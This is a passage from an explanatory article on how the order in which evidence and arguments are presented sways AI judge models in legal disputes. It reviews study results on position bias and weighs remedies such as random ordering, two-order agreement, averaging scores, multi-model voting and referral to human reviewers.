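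The deposit dispute can illustrate this reasoning. Suppose a judge model scores the landlord's case at 5.0 and the tenant's at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, whoever comes first wins, so each party wins half the readings, as if the model had no preference. At temperature 1, the scores vary from run to run. If this variation changes the first party's score by anything from −0.4 to +0.4, with every value equally likely, the tenant wins 87.5% of the time when first and 37.5% when second. The average is 62.5%, which shows the preference for the tenant that the order effect hid at temperature 0.

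Yin and colleagues found such preferences. In all 12 combinations of model and quality level for the colours, the model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it significantly preferred one of the two colours in 8 of the 12 combinations. In one comparison of applicants, a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as the other. Order can therefore lead a model to pick an option it would otherwise choose less often.

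Yin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of colours in which neither consistently won, so their result doesn't show that order can overturn a strong preference. "Inferior" means inferior by the model's own choices, since no colour is objectively right, and a ratio of 1.5 is only 60% against 40%. For a court, though, even a 60–40 preference is a view of the merits, and the party it favours should win a civil case whichever side is presented first.

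The guilt ratings are harder to explain as tie-breaking, because a model that rates guilt from 1 to 10 doesn't have to choose between two parties. Order might still determine which of two neighbouring numbers it gives, such as 5 or 6, but that could shift the average by at most one point. GPT-4o's average rose by 1.23 points with one rating and 1.80 with two, so order must have changed how the model weighed the evidence.

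Tie-breaking also leaves the direction open. Two models could find the same appeal equally close and favour opposite parties.

### Preferences of particular models

A model with a fixed preference for one position should favour that position whatever the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest to doing so. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang and colleagues asked it and two other models to compare pairs of summaries in both orders, with ties allowed. Haiku's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. It chose the summary shown second both times in 794 of these and the one shown first both times in one. The other 113 followed neither pattern.

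Haiku also favoured the second party in the appeals, by 23 flips to 2 with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the published percentages imply a split of 24 to 3. This similarity to the summary results is striking because legal arguments and summaries have little in common. A preference for the letter B can't explain the result in the appeals, because Haiku answered with a party's name.

The other two models behaved differently on the same summaries. GPT-4o-mini chose whichever summary came second both times in 273 comparisons and whichever came first in 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was closer to even, with 68 for the second and 38 for the first, and its verdict depended on the order in only 142 comparisons altogether.

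Other models don't keep to one direction. This table combines results from Shi and colleagues, where a negative score means a lean towards the first answer, with the legal experiments:

| Model | General questions | Programming tasks | Legal disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.12 | −0.12 | Later evidence gained in the Polish cases |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.01 | 0.22 | The last party gained in the Chinese cases |

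GPT-4o favoured the first answer in both of Shi and colleagues' tests, but gave more weight to the later evidence in the Polish cases. A fixed preference for one position can't produce both results, which fit better with Bessis and colleagues' distinction between the order of evidence and the position of the options.

Models from the same company sometimes share a tendency. All four Claude models that Shi and colleagues tested leaned towards the second answer in both tests, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only negligibly on general questions. Both Claude models tested on the appeals favoured the second party. But the tendency can reverse with the task. Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku preferred the first of two high-quality colours.

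Other preferences can reduce the effect of position. Claude 3 Haiku chose an applicant called Christopher Taylor over one called Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 direct comparisons, although Yin and colleagues had varied the résumés and the order. They think such name preferences largely explain why position affected this model less when it chose applicants than when it chose colours. A low flip rate can therefore mean that another irrelevant factor is determining the outcome, and a swap test can't detect a bias towards a name if the model chooses that name in both orders.

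### Merits and order together

The formula in BayesJudge, in which order raises or lowers the odds, shows how a model's preferences can combine with how close a case is. Researchers can also estimate both from the verdicts. For example, if the tenant wins 60% of the time when presented first and 80% when presented second, the odds of the tenant winning are 1.5 and 4, respectively.

- Odds on the merits: √(1.5 × 4) ≈ 2.45, or a 71% chance of winning.
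- Push from coming second: √(4/1.5) ≈ 1.63.

Multiplying 2.45 by 1.63 gives back the odds of 4, and dividing gives 1.5.

By this method, coming second multiplied a summary's odds of winning by about 1.25 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 3.1 with GPT-4o-mini and 110 with Claude Haiku 4.5. With a factor of 110, the second summary would win slightly more often than not even if the first had odds of 99:1 on the merits, which is too extreme to take literally. Zhang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where even a weak preference can decide every close comparison the same way, so the estimate partly reflects how consistent Haiku's preference is.

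A push on the odds fits the results better than pure tie-breaking, because a push can shift a rating or override a mild preference as well as decide close cases. The formula is weakest in assuming that each model has a single push. GPT-4o's order effects ran in opposite directions for answers and evidence, and the push in Yin and colleagues' experiment changed direction with the quality of the options. A push measured on summaries is therefore a poor estimate of the push in a lawsuit.

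### Are stronger models less affected?

Li and colleagues gave eight models about 14,000 general knowledge questions in English, moving the right answer through all four positions. The table shows some of their results as the gap in points between each model's best and worst positions. The last column shows the test with 20 documents. The number in a Qwen model's name is how many billions of parameters, or values learned in training, it has.

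| Model | Immediate answer | Step-by-step answer | Answer in one of 20 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias. That is mostly true when the models work step by step, but much less so when they answer immediately. When answering immediately, Qwen3-235B had almost twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion parameters, also had a larger gap than Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 was steady in both conditions, but its gap rose to 8.1 points, the largest of the eight models, when the prompt added five examples of step-by-step reasoning.

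They also describe models with a separate reasoning stage as nearly immune to position bias. This claim is based on two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to remove. They examined 65 questions from the 20-document test that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered better with the reasoning stage. Without that stage, the model had failed to compare conflicting documents in about 25 of them and had overlooked the most relevant document in 18. Conflicting documents are common in lawsuits, so this is a reason to expect reasoning to help a judge model.

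In the divided appeals, however, more reasoning didn't make the verdicts steadier. This may be because sound reasoning can lead to either result in an appeal that split the judges, and the order of the arguments may influence which one the model reaches. When a question has a right answer, reasoning can lead a model to it from any starting point.

Larger models did give steadier verdicts in the appeals. The 20 set-ups in Suttle and Lillis allow eight comparisons between a larger and a smaller model from the same company with similar reasoning settings, and the larger model had the lower flip rate in all eight. For example, with more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a flip rate of 11.2%, compared with 27.2% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

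Part of this advantage is probably lower noise, because in all eight comparisons the larger model was also more consistent when it was given no arguments. Noise can't create a net lean towards one party, and that lean was smaller in the larger model in only five of the eight comparisons. With reasoning on, for example, Qwen3-32B was further from an even split than Qwen3-8B. A larger model therefore gives steadier verdicts, but it doesn't reliably treat the two positions more equally.

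*Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* found, outside the law, that newer models aren't always better. The newest models with a relevant result are GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In a non-legal task, their choices between two qualities for a future update sometimes depended on the order of the options. No experiment that reordered evidence or arguments in a legal dispute included either model.

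## Ways of correcting for order and what they cost

Telling the models to be impartial did not remove the order effect in the Polish cases, so the more promising remedies change how the model is used. A court or arbitration service could randomise the order, accept a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, average the scores from both orders, have several models vote, or refer doubtful cases to a person.

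In the divided appeals, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the winner in 21 of 116 swaps, favouring the party presented second in 18 and the party presented first in 3. The 116 pairs of readings came from only 15 appeals, but we treat them as 116 separate disputes between a claimant and a defendant to make the arithmetic easier to follow.

### Random order

The simplest remedy is to toss a coin in each dispute and put the claimant's material first if it lands heads. This adds almost no computation, because the model still reads each case only once.

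If claimants always came first, Sonnet would award 18 of the 21 order-dependent disputes to defendants and 3 to claimants. If a coin toss decides who goes first, each side can expect to win 10.5 of them, so neither has an advantage on average.

However, the coin flip doesn't make any individual verdict less dependent on order. In those 21 disputes, the loser would have won if the coin had landed the other way. Nobody can tell which disputes these are, because the model reads each case in only one order.

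Courts already leave something to chance when they assign cases to judges at random. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges despite random assignment. This practice is a weak justification for choosing the order of arguments by coin toss, since a model can reread a case in the other order far more easily than a court can hold a second hearing before another judge.

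### Accepting only verdicts that agree

Under the two-order rule, the model judges each case in both orders, in separate sessions, and the verdict stands only if the same party wins both times. With Sonnet, the rule yields a verdict in 95 disputes and leaves 21 undecided. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling such a disagreement a tie or sending the case to a person.

The rule requires twice as much reading, and someone still has to deal with the cases it leaves undecided. In the appeals, it would have left 13 undecided with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 67 with GPT-5-nano on minimal reasoning.

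More accurate models tend to leave fewer cases undecided. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested eight judge models on LLMBar, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The flip rate fell from 32.0% for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, to between 11.7% and 14.7% for four MiniMax models. Across all eight models, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957.

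Part of that correlation follows from arithmetic. When one answer is right, every flip includes one wrong verdict, so a model that is right in 95% of readings can flip in at most 10% of pairs. The flip rate has no such limit in an appeal with no agreed right answer, so a more accurate model may help less there.

The two-order rule can also lower a model's measured accuracy. Soumik (2026), in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Shi and colleagues' study, compared ways of correcting five judge models. These are the results on 200 LLMBar questions when a disagreement counted as a tie:

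| Judge model | One reading | Two-order rule | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% | −11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% | −7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% | −6.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% | −4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% | −1.5 |

Soumik's text gives the loss as 4 to 13 points, but the published scores show a loss of 1.5 to 11.1 points for the rule alone. The 13-point loss occurred with Llama when the rule was combined with a longer prompt.

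Suppose a model answers 100 such questions in both orders. It is right both times on 70, wrong both times on 14, and changes its answer on 16. Each of those 16 has one right answer and one wrong one, so asking every question once in a random order would give about 70 + 8 = 78 right answers. Under the two-order rule, the 16 become ties. A tie is never the right answer on LLMBar, so the score falls to 70, a loss equal to half the flip rate.

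The remaining verdicts are more reliable, however, with 70 of 84 (83%) correct, compared with 78% before. Withheld verdicts count as errors on the benchmark, which lowers the model's score even though its judgment is no worse. On MT-Bench, where people had called 24% of the pairs ties, the same rule raised all five models' agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

Soumik suggests that a longer prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, makes verdicts steadier and so leaves fewer ties. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 33% to 12%, but none of the other four models had fewer ties. In single readings, Sonnet 4 called 24% of pairs ties, but only 4% when asked to reason step by step, and this drop probably explains most of the fall.

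### Why a tie is not neutral

A lawsuit has to end with somebody paying or not paying, so a tie needs a legal consequence. In a civil case the claimant normally has the burden of proof, which means that the claimant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If a court treated every disagreement between the two readings as an even balance, all 21 undecided disputes would go to defendants:

| Procedure | Claimants win | Defendants win |
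|---|---|---|
| Claimant always first | 3 | 18 |
| Claimant always second | 18 | 3 |
| Random order, on average | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Disagreement counts as a tie | 0 | 21 |

Claimants would do worse under this rule than if the model always read their side first, the order that hurts them most with Sonnet. In the plastering dispute, the plasterer would get none of the $14,000. The builder, who has to prove the counterclaim, would get nothing for the repairs either.

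The burden of proof doesn't justify this result, because a flip doesn't show that the evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose a model's view of the merits favours the claimant by 3:1, a 75% chance, but going second multiplies a party's odds by 4 and going first divides them by 4. This is a weaker effect than Zhang and colleagues found for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge*. The claimant's odds are then 12:1 when it goes second and 3:4 when it goes first. A model that always picks the likelier winner would give a different verdict in each order, and treating that flip as a tie would defeat a claimant who should win comfortably on the civil standard.

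In a criminal case, acquitting on a tie is easier to defend, because the law already resolves reasonable doubt in the defendant's favour. The burden of proof settles only doubts about facts, so it doesn't help when the parties disagree about what the law means, as they did in many of the divided appeals.

### Stable verdicts can be wrong

A model that picks winners at random will pick the same one in both orders about half the time. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning may have been answering almost at random in the appeals, but it still chose the same winner in 49 of 116 pairs, and the two-order rule would accept all 49 verdicts.

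A model can also make the same error in both orders. Soumik gave the five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the models strongly favored the formatted version, by 0.40 to 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1, even after averaging over both positions. Two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time in a sample of 30 pairs. Applying the two-order rule changed the models' preferences by no more than 0.06.

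If judge models prefer neatly formatted legal submissions, a landlord who files one could win in both orders for that reason alone. Swapping the order of the submissions would not reveal this bias, so a court would have to put both sides' documents into the same format to prevent it.

### Averaging over both orders

When a model gives a score instead of naming a winner, a court can average the scores from the two orders. GPT-4o's average guilt rating in the Polish cases was 3.54 with the incriminating evidence first and 4.77 with it last, so the midpoint is about 4.2. Averaging gives every case a result that doesn't shift systematically when the two blocks of evidence are swapped.

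The midpoint isn't necessarily the score that the model would give without an order effect. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, make this point about probabilities, using the same kind of formula as *BayesJudge*. Suppose the odds of guilt on the merits are 12:1, and order multiplies or divides them by 3:

- Incriminating evidence last: 36:1, or 97.3%.
- Incriminating evidence first: 4:1, or 80.0%.
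- Average of the two probabilities: 88.6%.
- Probability on the merits: 92.3%.

A court that required a 90% probability to convict would acquit if it used the average, even though the merits justify conviction. Averaging pulls probabilities towards 50% but never past it, so under this formula it doesn't change the winner in a civil case, where the threshold is 50%. Taking the square root of the product of the two odds avoids the problem, since √(36 × 4) = 12, which is the odds on the merits.

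Cai and colleagues estimate how much order affects each model's choices from many comparisons, sometimes without showing any pair in both orders. For example, if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, choosing whichever is listed first each time, the merits alone can't explain the cycle. The two sides of a lawsuit are compared only with each other, so such cycles can't arise, and the model has to read at least some disputes in both orders. Cai and colleagues warn that judge models can differ systematically from people even after this correction.

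Averaging suits some legal questions better than others. If the model awards the plasterer $14,000 in one order and nothing in the other, the average is $7,000, an amount that neither reading supports. The parties might accept it as a settlement, but it doesn't determine whether the ceilings were sound.

The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the amount of evidence. Two blocks of evidence have two orders and three have six, but the twelve pieces of evidence in the safe theft experiments have 479,001,600. A court could average only over a random sample of that many orders, so the result would depend partly on which orders were drawn.

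### Several models voting

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide to building AI systems, recommends using several judge models with different orders and combining their verdicts. Voting can cancel preferences that differ between models, but it strengthens those they share. All three models in *BayesJudge* favoured whichever summary came second, so in a close case they might vote unanimously for the party presented second.

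Varying the order between models doesn't cancel the order effect when the panel has an odd number of members. Suppose that in a close deposit dispute, three models each choose whichever party's side they read second. If two read the tenant's side second and one reads the landlord's, the tenant wins two to one. To give both parties the same treatment, every model has to read the case in both orders, which takes six readings.

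Voting is also less useful when models make the same mistakes. Statisticians estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth from the number of models, n, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions and its best member on 71.8%. In two further tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, much less often than nine independent judges would be when unanimous.

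Newer models are more accurate but no more independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers to general prompts. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Because their votes had a correlation of 0.56, the three together were worth about 1.4 independent votes. The majority was right on 93.3% of pairs, barely more than a single model.

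Hossain and colleagues also tried a panel of eleven that included five weaker, openly available models. This panel was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right less often, at 91.5%. A court would therefore gain little by adding weaker models just because they make different mistakes.

Asking one model several times can reduce random variation between its answers, but the order effect remains if the model reads the same order each time. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% on LLMBar with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. These scores alone are weak evidence of the limits of repeated voting, because voting shouldn't help a judge that is wrong more than half the time. Better evidence comes from the correlations between repeated votes on LLMBar, which were at least 0.94 for the Qwen models and at least 0.66 for the MiniMax models.

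### Referral to a person

A court could let the 95 stable verdicts stand and have a person decide the other 21 disputes (18%), which probably include many of the closest cases. A human arbitrator already reviews every draft from the AI Arbitrator, and running each case in both orders would show that person which drafts most need an independent look at the evidence.

Referring a case to a person removes the model's order effect from the final decision, but it can introduce a human one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested people as judges of written debates about four detective puzzles, rather than legal cases.

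In each debate, two language models accused different suspects, taking three turns each. Each of the 369 online participants read one debate, without seeing the original story, and chose the suspect they thought was guilty. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In most of the debates, the researchers had made one side more persuasive in ways such as adding jargon or length. The gap was wider among the 72 people who read an unaltered debate, who were right 75% of the time when that side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

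This gap may not be due entirely to order, because the researchers never swapped the order of the speakers within a puzzle. The correct side always spoke first in the quarterback and necklace puzzles and second in the trophy and briefcase puzzles, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different puzzles. Among participants who explained their choice, 51% were right about the trophy and 29% about the briefcase, so a difference in difficulty can produce a 22-point gap even when the order is the same.

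Six language models also judged the unaltered debates, and they gave 8 right answers out of 12 on the trophy and briefcase puzzles and 5 out of 12 on the others. This suggests that those two puzzles weren't simply harder, although the models may have had their own preference for the second speaker. Running each debate with the speakers reversed would settle the question.

Even the participants who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time, and experience in judging debates didn't reliably help. The Swiss and Polish experiments showed that order affects professional judges too. Those judges gave more weight to what came last, whereas the side that spoke first in the puzzles seemed to have an advantage. A court therefore can't assume that a human reviewer's order effect will offset the model's.

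As a precaution, two people can read each referred case in opposite orders, with a third deciding if they disagree. The 21 disputes would then need at least 42 readings. The reviewers should form a view before they see the model's drafts, because experiments cited in *Man and machine* found that information judges have already received can anchor their decisions. The drafts may still be useful afterwards. Suttle and Lillis noticed that judge models occasionally named a winner who didn't match their own reasoning, and a person comparing the two drafts could catch that mistake.
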